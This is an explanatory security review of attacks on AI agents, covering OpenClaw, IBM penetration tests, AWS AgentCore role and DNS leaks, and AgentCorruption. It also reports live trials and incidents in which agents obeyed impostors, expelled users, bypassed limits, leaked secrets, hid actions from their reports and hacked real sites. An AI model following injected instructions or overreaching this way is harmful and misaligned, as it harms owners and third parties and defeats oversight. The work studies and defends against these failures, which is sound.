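The developers of each part relied on another part to do the checks. The tool's code did not verify that the address was safe, and the gateway let anyone with permission to run commands also set the rules for those commands.

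The researchers reconstructed this chain from the code changes that fixed it. They call it unauthenticated, and the attacker does start without a password, but the first step requires an injection or some other influence over the model, and the third requires a way to reach the gateway. If Ruth's gateway accepts only local connections, the attacker would also need something like the browser route in depthfirst's attack.

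The study's references appear to misidentify the first flaw as CVE-2026-25253, the one in the control page. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) lists the same code change under a different flaw, in the agent's gateway tool. Both flaws involve a false gateway address and a leaked token, but the control-page attack supplies the address through a web link and does not involve the model.

In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described another such leak in a different OpenClaw feature. The feature could send the gateway's credentials to an address the model had chosen, but only one on the same machine.

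### What a patch can and cannot end

Most of the flaws in the gateway and the chat channels are ordinary software bugs. The program had information that could tell the owner from a stranger, such as a permanent account number or the browser's mark on a click, but didn't use it. Once the developers add the right check, the attack fails every time, whatever the attacker writes. Many of the fixes for the chat channels only removed code.

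Some advisories concern injection, but their patches each close one route and leave the underlying weakness in place. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four such routes, including folder names and the description of a Slack channel. OpenClaw placed the channel description among the model's standing instructions. It can stop doing that, but it still has to give the model emails, because reading them is the agent's job.

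Another advisory concerned messages between agent sessions. When one session sent work to another, OpenClaw stored the message as if the user had typed it, so an attacker who had manipulated the first session could command the second with the owner's apparent authority. The patch records where each message came from, puts a short note in front of it for the model, and keeps such messages out of the session's memory. The program enforces the memory restriction, but the note is only text that the model may disregard.

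Suwansathit and colleagues want OpenClaw to record where every piece of text in the context came from and use those records to decide whether to allow a tool call. The decision would happen outside the model, so injected instructions couldn't override it. But if a user asks for a reply to a museum and the context also contains a stranger's email, the records would show only that both were present, not which one led to the call.

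Ordinary patches can still reduce what an injection achieves. One patch already stops injected instructions from using the gateway tool to send the token to an attacker's server. OpenClaw could also limit Zenity's attack by requiring the owner to confirm each new chat channel somewhere the agent can't reach. The model might still follow the instructions in the shared document, but the attacker's bot couldn't connect until the owner approved the channel.

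## Penetration tests of sandboxes and hosted agent platforms

The damage from a successful injection depends on the limits around the agent. Researchers examine those limits with penetration tests, in which they attack either a system with its operator's permission or a copy they have set up themselves. Like the disclosures above, a successful test shows that an attack is possible but not how often criminals use it. Testers also choose their targets, keep trying until something works and often have advantages such as access to the source code.

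### Four layers around the agent

Suppose the museum that hires Ruth puts an agent on its website to answer visitors' questions, and a visitor manages to inject instructions. Four layers can still limit the harm:

- A command filter checks each command that the model requests and blocks those the developers consider dangerous.
- A container or a small virtual machine encloses the agent's code. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, while each virtual machine runs its own, which makes it harder to break out of.
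- Network limits restrict which addresses the enclosed code can reach, so an attacker may be unable to send stolen data out.
- A cloud role restricts what the agent can do elsewhere in the museum's cloud account. The role is a named set of permissions, and the cloud provider gives the running agent temporary credentials for it.

A role's credentials often work from any computer. An attacker who obtains them can then use them outside the sandbox without breaching it, and the role's permissions become the main limit on the damage.

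### A GitHub assistant and its hidden instructions

In 2025 a team at IBM Research tested two unnamed proprietary agent systems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that both had much the same weaknesses as the open-source agents studied in most earlier research, despite companies' stricter coding standards and security reviews.

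One system was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs on GitHub, where people report bugs by opening an "issue". When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the assistant copied the project's code and gave one or more agents the issue text and all its comments. The agents looked for the faulty code and suggested a fix. The assistant then chose one of their answers, by majority vote or with a language model, and posted it as a comment. If the project had turned on editing, other agents then wrote the code change, which a developer could review before accepting it.

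The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor could read a project's code and file issues but couldn't change anything, and had to wait for one of the project's owners to apply the tag. An owner had write access to a project that used the assistant and wanted to reach other people's projects or the servers that ran the assistant. The testers had the assistant's source code and their own copy of the service. Eykholt and colleagues say this access only sped up their work, and that a determined outsider could have inferred similar information.

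GitHub issues use Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The testers put their instructions inside a link with no visible text, so a person reading the issue saw only blank space. The assistant read the raw text, including the hidden instructions. An owner could therefore read an issue carefully, find nothing wrong and apply the tag that started the attack.

The assistant didn't try to reproduce reported bugs. It compared the error messages in the issue with the code, and when the two didn't match, it often treated the issue as correct. A contributor could therefore corrupt the assistant's advice by inventing an error and telling it to edit its own copy of the code to match. The original code stayed the same, but the assistant could then propose a fix for a nonexistent fault, and that fix could introduce a real one if a developer accepted it.

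The assistant was also available to anyone, and it posted detailed comments even after an injection failed. An attacker could therefore refine the wording of an injection on their own project before trying it on a valuable one.

### From a bug report to the server

The same hidden instructions could take over the machine that ran the assistant. The assistant could run system commands, and its developers had built a filter that allowed only listed commands, banned certain options of those commands, and blocked the symbols that redirect output. They had based the list on the commands the assistant used most often in benchmark tests, leaving out dangerous ones such as the command that deletes files.

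But two of the permitted programs, one that edits text and one that finds files, can also start other programs. The developers had banned the file finder's best-known option for doing this but missed a similar one. The filter also skipped its list of forbidden commands once a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. These mistakes resemble the bugs in OpenClaw's command rules, which also relied on the text of commands.

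Once they had a command running, the testers made the container connect to a server they controlled, which they used to send further commands. The container had no network limit to block this connection. It could also reach cloud storage that held copies of the other projects using the assistant. A stranger who could only open an issue could therefore gain access to private code from unrelated projects.

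All the layers failed in this test, but they weren't equally important. A better command filter would have stopped these commands but might have missed others. Denying the container access to the other projects' code would have protected that code whatever commands got past the filter.

### A service for building agents

IBM's other test examined a service that let customers design their own chatbot agents. Customers could pick tools from a library, try the agent out and publish it at a randomly generated public web address. The testers wanted to know whether an attacker with an ordinary customer's access could get from the agent into the company's own systems. They didn't count being able to build a malicious agent as a flaw, since any such service allows that.

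Two tools made this possible. One ran Python code, and the other let customers write new tools. When the testers asked an agent to write and run code that would connect the container to their server, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe and then ran it anyway. The tool builder was even easier to exploit because its debugging page let customers run their own code directly, bypassing any safety training the model had.

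Once inside the container, the testers found few further barriers:

- The container could connect to any address on the internet.
- It had little filtering of the requests that programs make to the operating system, and it could reach sensitive resources on the host machine.
- The developers had left security certificates, the addresses of internal services and other information about the company's systems in it, which could help an attacker get further.
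- Its storage kept some data after a session ended, so one customer might be able to read files that another customer's agent had left behind.

If Ruth uploaded a client's contract to an agent on a service like this, an unrelated customer might later find it in the leftover data, even if her own agent behaved perfectly. Eykholt and colleagues observed that data survived between containers, but they describe leaks between users as a risk and don't report finding real customers' files.

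### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, IBM's team asked the developers what security measures they had in place. The GitHub assistant's developers considered anyone who tagged an issue to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This might be a defensible rule about who is responsible for the result, but as a security measure it depends on the person being able to see what they are approving, which the hidden link prevented.

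The developers of the agent-building service imposed few restrictions because they thought of it as a playground. They expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent for real work. But customers couldn't add network limits to the company's containers or clear out the storage, and a malicious customer would have had no reason to do either.

Developers also trusted the company's cloud systems, which had hosted ordinary applications securely and had monitoring to detect unusual behaviour. But unlike those applications, an agent can write new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring didn't flag the testers' activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The systems also didn't always record the agents' reasoning and actions, which would have made it harder to work out why an agent had misbehaved.

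Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, allowing outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and tying the agent's access to the task and the person it is working for. They also doubt that telling developers to be more careful will help much, since few are experts in both prompt injection and system security. They would rather have researchers supply ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call.

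### OpenClaw's sandbox in early 2026

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 to judge whether practice had improved since their tests. They found many more defences than in either proprietary system. It used lists of approved senders and tools, could run tools in containers, scanned skills for malicious code and checked its own settings for common mistakes. OpenClaw's developers had also announced mathematical proofs of some security properties, but had since withdrawn the code for them, so the reviewers couldn't tell what the proofs covered.

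The main weakness was that OpenClaw by default ran the main session, in which the owner talks to the agent, outside the sandbox. The agent in that session can reach its own program files, so an injected instruction could make it rewrite its code or settings and turn off the other protections one by one. If the owner lets administrator commands run without a password, the agent could also change users' passwords and give an attacker permanent control. The reviewers describe this attack as theoretical and don't report carrying it out, but depthfirst's demonstration, in which a stolen token was enough to switch off the sandbox, shows that disabling protections is realistic.

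Turning on the sandbox is not enough. Tool rules can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated precedence rules decide which one takes effect. An owner can easily write a valid policy that doesn't do what they intended, and an automatic check of the settings won't detect the mistake. The IBM team also found a flaw in the container code that could exhaust the machine's resources by leaving containers behind.

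This review is only indirect evidence about whether companies have improved, because OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant and the IBM team doesn't report retesting the two proprietary systems. The argument for the comparison is that companies often copy or draw on influential open-source agents. That is plausible, as Meta's Muse shows, but a company that borrows OpenClaw's design can still run it in a much stricter sandbox.

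### AgentCore and the leak through name lookups

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers stricter isolation with Bedrock AgentCore, which Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes as a managed service for building, deploying and coordinating agents. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine. The published attacks on AgentCore described here exploited the network limits and the cloud roles, and none needed to break out of a virtual machine.

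The network problem affected AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code for agents. Its Sandbox mode was supposed to cut the code off from the outside network but still allowed DNS lookups, which query a chain of servers for the numerical address behind a domain name. An attacker who owns a domain also controls the server that answers lookups for names within it. Code in the sandbox can put a piece of stolen data into such a name and look it up, and the attacker reads the data from the query. The server's answer can carry instructions back to the code.

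The security company BeyondTrust disclosed this leak in March 2026. In April, Hadad (2026) demonstrated the same kind of leak in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, written for Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. According to PointGuard AI's *Bedrock Agents Escaped the Sandbox and Shared Each Other’s Memories*, AWS rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 but declined to make a permanent fix. Instead, it changed its documentation and advised customers who need real isolation to use a private network, where they can set the rules themselves.

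Only code already running in the sandbox can leak data this way, so the flaw doesn't give an outsider access by itself. But it does undermine sandboxing, a common response to prompt injection. For example, a museum might have let an agent analyse its donor records in Sandbox mode because the name suggested that no data could get out.

### A setup tool that gave every agent the same reach

The more serious AgentCore problem concerned the role that AWS's starter toolkit creates for a new agent. The toolkit sets up everything the agent needs with one command, including a place to run, a memory store and a repository for its software package. Unit 42 found that the role's permissions covered the new agent's resources and every other resource of the same type in the company's AWS account.

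Suppose the museum used the toolkit to set up its visitor agent and a second, internal agent that writes to donors. An attacker who has taken over the visitor agent can reach the donor agent in three steps:

1. The attacker uses the role to download the donor agent's software package, which contains its source code.
2. A settings file in the package gives the identifier of the donor agent's memory store. The role already permitted access to the memory, and the attacker lacked only this identifier.
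3. The attacker reads the donor agent's past conversations or plants false ones.

The role also let the visitor agent start any other agent in the account and use any code interpreter. Interpreters have their own roles. If the museum had given one of them access to its accounts database, the attacker could have used that interpreter as another confused deputy by sending it code to access the database, which the visitor agent's own role didn't include.

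Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode" and reported it to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied that the toolkit's roles grant more than least privilege allows and that customers should keep them out of production. It also added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, the security company Mitigant has since turned the attack into a repeatable exercise with one malicious agent and one victim, and notes that companies that missed the warning are still exposed in production.

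Unit 42 assumed that the attacker had already compromised an agent. It therefore showed how much a hijacked agent could access, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to get the role's credentials.

### AgentCorruption

Zenity supplied that first step in October 2026 with an attack it named AgentCorruption. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it in detail. Virtual machines in Amazon's cloud can request temporary credentials for their role from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. Programs need these credentials to do their work, but any program on the machine that can make web requests can request them.

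The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to their own server, and it did. The same request also worked with a tool for running system commands. Zenity concluded that the "isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". The test doesn't show how many companies' agents would have obeyed, because the researchers chose the agent's design and tools. Another model might have refused, and an agent with no way to make outgoing requests couldn't have complied.

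The researchers could also use the stolen credentials on their own computer, without the agent. The default role determined what they could do next, and it again covered all AgentCore agents in the same account and region (a geographical group of Amazon's data centres).

| What the role permitted | What the researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| List the groups of log files | Find every agent in the region, along with the identifiers of their memory stores |
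| Download software packages | Read other agents' source code and anything else in the package |
| Start agents | Talk to internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| List users, sessions and messages | Read private conversations |
| Add and delete messages | Change conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Fetch stored secrets | Obtain API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services |

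This attack was simpler than the one Unit 42 described because the attacker could find the memory identifiers in the log files instead of searching through software packages. The stored secrets could also let the attacker reach services outside Amazon. If the museum's donor agent could send mail through an outside provider, the attacker could take the credential for that connection and use it directly at the provider, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens.

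The researchers also wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory. These entries told an agent to fetch a page from the attacker's website before every answer and follow the instructions there. Stolen role credentials expire within hours, but the altered memory would remain, and employees would keep talking to what looked like their usual company agent. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports that the researchers used planted instructions to make an agent send later conversations to the attacker.

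### The arithmetic of a shared role

A shared role ties the safety of every agent to the least protected one. Suppose a company has $n$ agents, and each has an independent chance $p$ of falling to an injection in a given year. If each agent has its own narrow role, the expected number of agents under an attacker's control is $np$. If all of them share a role that reaches every other agent, a single success exposes all $n$, so the expected number is

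$$n\left(1 - (1-p)^n\right).$$

If 20 agents each have a 2% chance of being compromised, sharing a role raises the expected number of compromised agents from 0.4 to about 6.6. The increase is largest for an agent that the company has protected well. The museum's donor agent may never read a stranger's text and might be close to safe on its own, but with the shared role, its risk is at least as high as that of the visitor agent, which talks to strangers all day.

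These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured $p$ for AgentCore agents. Companies that use the same model for all their agents also can't treat the risks as independent. If one message works on all 20 agents, narrow roles won't reduce the number compromised, but they still help if the attacker can reach only the public agents.

### Amazon's fixes and its objection

Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the role's broad permissions on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, AWS moved newly deployed agents to a newer version of the metadata service. Spcnet.it explains that a program must now send a different type of request to get a session token before it can ask for credentials. A tool that can only fetch web pages cannot do this. An agent that can run system commands could still make both requests, so the theft is harder but still possible.

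AWS took much longer to restrict the role. It told Zenity in late February that it was working on the cause, and in April it closed the report about credentials as merely informative. The role's permissions were unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June, seven months after Unit 42 had reported a very similar role. By 29 September, AWS had removed the permissions to start other agents, read private conversations and fetch stored secrets, and had narrowed others. Cornelißen notes that Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made these changes.

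AWS disputes that any of this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". This position has some merit, because cloud providers generally leave it to customers to decide what their roles may do, the metadata service worked as intended, and by early 2026 the documentation warned against using the toolkit's roles in production. But a company that follows a setup tool's defaults may not know that it has made a decision about permissions. AWS has also argued for the opposite default, which is to deny everything that nobody has explicitly allowed. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on guidance from AWS and the training organisation SANS that treats this default as the real control and instructions in a prompt as only suggestions.

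Zenity has a commercial interest. It announced a security product for AgentCore (Zenity, 2025) three weeks before it first reported the problem to AWS. Its account of the role is still credible, because Unit 42 independently found much the same permissions, and AWS does not deny that the attack worked, though it objects to the word "vulnerability".

Spcnet.it found no known case of criminals using AgentCorruption, and no CVE number for it. The lack of a CVE number is little evidence of safety, since AWS doesn't consider the behaviour a flaw. The lack of known cases is more reassuring, but a company could miss an attack because a thief with a role's credentials makes requests that the role permits. The company would have to notice that the requests came from an unfamiliar address.

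A narrower default may not fix the roles that companies created earlier, so they need to check those themselves. A safer metadata service also closes only one route to the credentials. In late September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two flaws in AgentCore's development software that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach its AWS credentials from there. If the museum's visitor agent has a role that covers only its own files, an attacker who uses one of these flaws takes over the visitor agent but gets nothing from the donor agent.

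## How agents use the access they are given: a live trial and incident reports

A narrow role or a strict sandbox limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed. It may obey someone who has no right to give it orders. It may also carry out its owner's request by means the owner never allowed, with no attacker involved. *Agents of Chaos*, the live laboratory study, is the most detailed record of agents obeying unauthorized people. Evidence of agents overreaching on their own comes from a controlled experiment and from incident reports.

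### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in early 2026. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat network Discord. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another Discord server. The agents handled their own email and could run any command on their virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights.

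The agents introduced themselves by email to members of the lab, and twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. Everyone else was a "non-owner," with no right to command the agent. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

### Obeying people who aren't the owner

One researcher asked Doug and Mira, agents belonging to her colleague Andy, to run commands, transfer files and reveal file contents. They did most of what she asked, even when she gave no reason and the task was of no use to Andy. Doug refused another researcher's request to arrange a meeting with Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

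An agent called Ash gave other people's emails to a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher complained about lost emails, rejected the agent's suggestions, accused it of breaching his privacy and told it that time was running out. He then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying it would be faster to filter a list himself. Ash produced a file of 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text too, Ash gave him nine unrelated emails in full.

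The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and planted his social security number, bank account and medical details in his mail. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis passed it on with nothing removed. The refusal seems to have depended on whether the request named something sensitive, so it gave little protection against anyone who asked for the surrounding text. A rule that only Danny may receive his mail would have covered both requests.

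Emotional pressure also worked on Ash. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologized and offered to remove his name. The researcher rejected each concession as too small, and Ash went on to delete all the researchers' names from its memory and agree to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still answered whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute anyone. Ash dropped its agreement to leave after a single message from its owner, Chris.

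Non-owners could also use up an owner's resources. One told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, but the task had no end point. In another test, about ten messages of 10 megabytes each filled an agent's email server.

OpenClaw's developers would probably not count most of this as a security failure, because their trust model doesn't cover a Discord server shared with non-owners. But the agents sometimes refused requests from non-owners, and an owner who saw those refusals could easily believe the software was enforcing a boundary.

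### A false owner

Several researchers failed to impersonate Chris before one succeeded. That researcher first asked Ash for sensitive information under his own name, and Ash refused and referred him to Chris. He then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the researcher's permanent Discord ID hadn't changed.

The attacker then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". This conversation didn't include the earlier refusals, and Ash accepted him as its owner because of the name and the tone of his messages. It followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and record of the people it dealt with. He also changed the agent's name and gave himself administrative control.

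A similar attack worked on OpenClaw's allowlists, where the gateway's own code compared the display names. Here the model had to identify the speaker, and it reached different conclusions in two conversations with the same person. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. The model would still have to make the comparison each time. Checking the ID in the gateway would be more reliable because messages in the conversation couldn't change the result.

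After the two weeks, another researcher posed as Chris to spread a rumour. She told Ash that a man with an invented name was threatening people and ordered it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several participants were asking her about the message. It also tried to publish the claim on Moltbook, but its account there was temporarily suspended.

### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

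In the most elaborate attack, a non-owner persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" of rules for running the Discord server. He kept the text in a GitHub Gist, a page he could edit at any time, and Ash saved the link in its memory file.

He then added holidays on which special rules applied. On one of them, a "security test day", the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When he reminded Ash to check the date against the constitution, Ash sent Flux an email that tried to manipulate it into shutting down. He also added a table of banned members with invented offences. Ash, which had the power to remove people from the server, enforced the bans by expelling several members, including researchers. Without being told to, Ash also shared the link to the constitution with other agents and explained it to them.

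This is an indirect injection, but the harmful text was added after Ash agreed to the document. Ash had accepted a link, and the page behind it could change without Ash's owner knowing. Moltbook's operator could likewise change the instruction file that agents fetched from the site every four hours. Scanning the page once, when the agent first saves the link, would not catch later changes. The owner would have to approve a fixed copy, and then approve each change.

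### Attacks that failed

Agents also resisted many attacks. In one test, a non-owner asked an agent to post a fake system announcement that would make other agents send their identifiers to an outside address. The harmful part was encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The agent decoded it, recognized an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in a photograph of a note on a corkboard, typed fake commands to switch off its safety settings, and wrapped requests in tags that claimed administrator authority. The agent refused more than 14 variations of the attack.

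Other agents refused to help forge an email's sender or to hand over their configuration files. Doug and Mira worked out a shared safety policy after one of them flagged a researcher's requests as manipulation.

Crude, obvious attacks, such as messages full of fake system tags, failed. Requests that looked like ordinary ones from a colleague succeeded, such as one for a list of emails needed by a deadline. Walsh saw much the same pattern when testing OpenClaw's mail summaries, where the successful emails contained a mundane claim about an address. A model that has learned to recognize the form of known injections may therefore still comply with a stranger's polite, ordinary request.

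### What single counterexamples can establish

Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that certain failures exist, not to measure how common they are, so one example of each is enough. If a developer believes that an agent won't let a stranger take administrative control, the false Chris case disproves this for at least one realistic configuration. The developer can then add a check without knowing how often the attack works.

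The study can't provide an attack success rate, because the researchers kept no full record of failed attempts. It also can't show which model is safer. Ash and Jarvis, which had most of the worst breaches, both ran on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers didn't try the same attacks on the Claude agents. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up. The agents' tools were unrestricted, so a successful deception could do more damage than it would with restricted tools.

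The refusals establish even less than the breaches. If an attack fails $n$ times in $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 14 failures, that is about 19%. Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random, and they learn from each failure. The defense against impersonating Chris seemed secure until someone thought of opening a new channel.

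### Overreach after ordinary errors

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to harmless errors when no attacker is involved. The researchers gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or analysing data at a web address, and then made something go wrong. They call unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error an "accidental meltdown".

The researchers ran the agents in containers that simulated seven types of error, then compared the results with runs of the same tasks without the error. Most runs used four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A small additional trial used Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model labelled each run using a list of 13 behaviours and rated their severity. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with 96.5% of its behaviour labels and 89.2% of its severity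 ratings.

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (about 65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Among 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found only one that did. Because the tasks were the same, the errors must account for nearly all of the difference.

The type of error mattered a lot. For each type, the table shows the most frequent behaviour of medium or high severity, with counts summed across the four agent programs running on GPT-5.

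| Error | Runs | Most frequent behaviour | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local file is missing | 72 | Reading unrelated local files | 53 |
| A script needs software that doesn't exist | 72 | Reading unrelated files, or contacting outsiders | 3 each |
| The agent lacks permission to read a file | 72 | Telling the user to weaken a protection | 42 |
| A file requires administrator rights | 72 | Disclosing private content | 45 |
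| A web address doesn't exist | 480 | Probing websites for hidden or alternative copies | 150 |
| A page lacks the requested details | 72 | Making false or unsupported claims | 3 |
| A site refuses further requests for now | 72 | Getting around the refusal | 44 |

In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file that contained a secret value. It searched the machine and found a log of administrator commands, which showed that it could run such commands too. It then printed all the machine's environment variables, which included the secret and the researchers' OpenAI key, and gave the user the secret without opening the file.

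In an early trial run, an agent running GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website. It guessed at other addresses on the site, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One of these was a published safety test that included requests for instructions to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

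Across all models, agents mentioned only 51% of their medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports. Even when they had carried out the behaviour successfully, they left it out 41% of the time. An owner who reads only the final report will therefore miss many of these behaviours.

### How much the 65% means

The figure applies only to runs that met an error. If one task in 20 runs into an error like these, and agents behave well otherwise, the overall rate would be

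$$0.05 \times 0.65 \approx 3\%.$$

Nobody has measured how often such errors occur in everyday tasks, so the 3% is only an illustration. The average also depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. GPT-5 agents almost never melted down when a page was missing details, so a test with more pages like that would have produced a lower average.

Some of the labels are also harsh. An agent that stops at a permission error and tells the user exactly which command would unlock the file can be rated medium severity, although stopping and explaining the obstacle is arguably what an owner would want. In the administrator-rights test, the user had asked for the protected value and the agent could use those rights without a password, so many owners would call that a completed task. But printing every secret on the machine to get one value is hard to defend under any definition.

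Better models may not solve the problem. In OpenAI's series, five of the 13 behaviours, including web probing and getting around access limits, became more frequent with each more capable model, though Jha and colleagues caution that they had few runs for most models. In the small trial with Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained a medium- or high-severity behaviour. When that trial tested a mode in which Claude Code keeps working until it reaches a stated goal, the number of such behaviours rose from 39 to 52. In one of these runs, the agent stopped at a network block, but the goal mode made it continue. It found a way past the block and saved the method in its memory, where later sessions could find it.

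### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases of overreach on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
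- Claude used URL shorteners, services that replace a web address with a short alias, to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch pages.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports the best-known case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, it filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of them. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before submission.

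Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the false tip. The police responded that the "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

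The form was open to the public, so the Haiku agent didn't break into anything. Its task was to perform actions on webpages it hadn't seen in advance. The test design apparently relied on the model to recognize that submitting some forms affects other people. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the danger during those tests, but an owner whose agent needs the web to do its job can't do the same.

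Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It withholds the names of the organisations and many details, partly at the organisations' request, so outsiders can't check that claim for most of the cases. The company has a clear interest in describing the impact as small. But it also published embarrassing behaviour by its own products, which makes it credible that the events happened.

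### More serious incidents in hacking tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe than four earlier ones.

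The false instruction explains some of this behaviour but perhaps not all of it. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company notes that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

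The search for further cases covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. Four cases in 481 million is not a meaningful rate, because most of those runs offered no similar opportunity. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives a more useful rate, at least for hacking exercises. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

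### The gym booking

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case of overreach by an AI personal assistant in everyday use, and other outlets retold the story. It is much less well documented than Anthropic's cases. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, identifies the agent's owner only as Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company. He asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

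The fullest retelling is *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In this version, Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether there was any way to move up. The agent removed the person in first place, which made Andrew third. He told it to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't. At his request, it then wrote to the software company to report the flaw.

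The story seems to rest on Andrew's word. The Chinese account mentions no confirmation from the gym or the software company, and Bonk (2026) hedges the claim in the headline, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The accounts also leave some doubt about how far the agent exceeded its instructions. Sharma writes that Andrew never asked it to remove anyone, but he may still have asked a question that invited it to try something.

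A later experiment by the company Aikido Security makes the story more plausible. Aikido built a booking site with the same kinds of weakness, and ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations in Tests* (2026) summarizes the results. The site enforced its seven-day booking limit only in the browser, so the server accepted later dates from any program that contacted it directly. The server also didn't check that the person cancelling a booking had made it. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, got past the limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two.

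Two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The experiment shows that an agent can behave as Andrew described when the site has these flaws, but it can't confirm what happened at the gym.

### Matching the safeguard to the failure

Ash and the gym agent failed in different ways that call for different protections. Ash misread who had authority over it when it obeyed someone posing as Chris. The gym agent was acting for its real owner, but it worked around a limit that applied to him by booking months ahead.

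An agent that misreads authority needs reliable information about who is asking, and the software around the model should act on that information. The gateway can compare permanent account IDs, give each person a separate session, and keep the owner's mail and commands out of other people's sessions. If a member of the translators' forum then wrote to Ruth's agent under the name "Ruth", the agent couldn't access her invoices in that session, even if the model accepted the claim. For drastic changes, such as appointing a new administrator, the gateway can ask for confirmation in a channel that Ruth has already verified.

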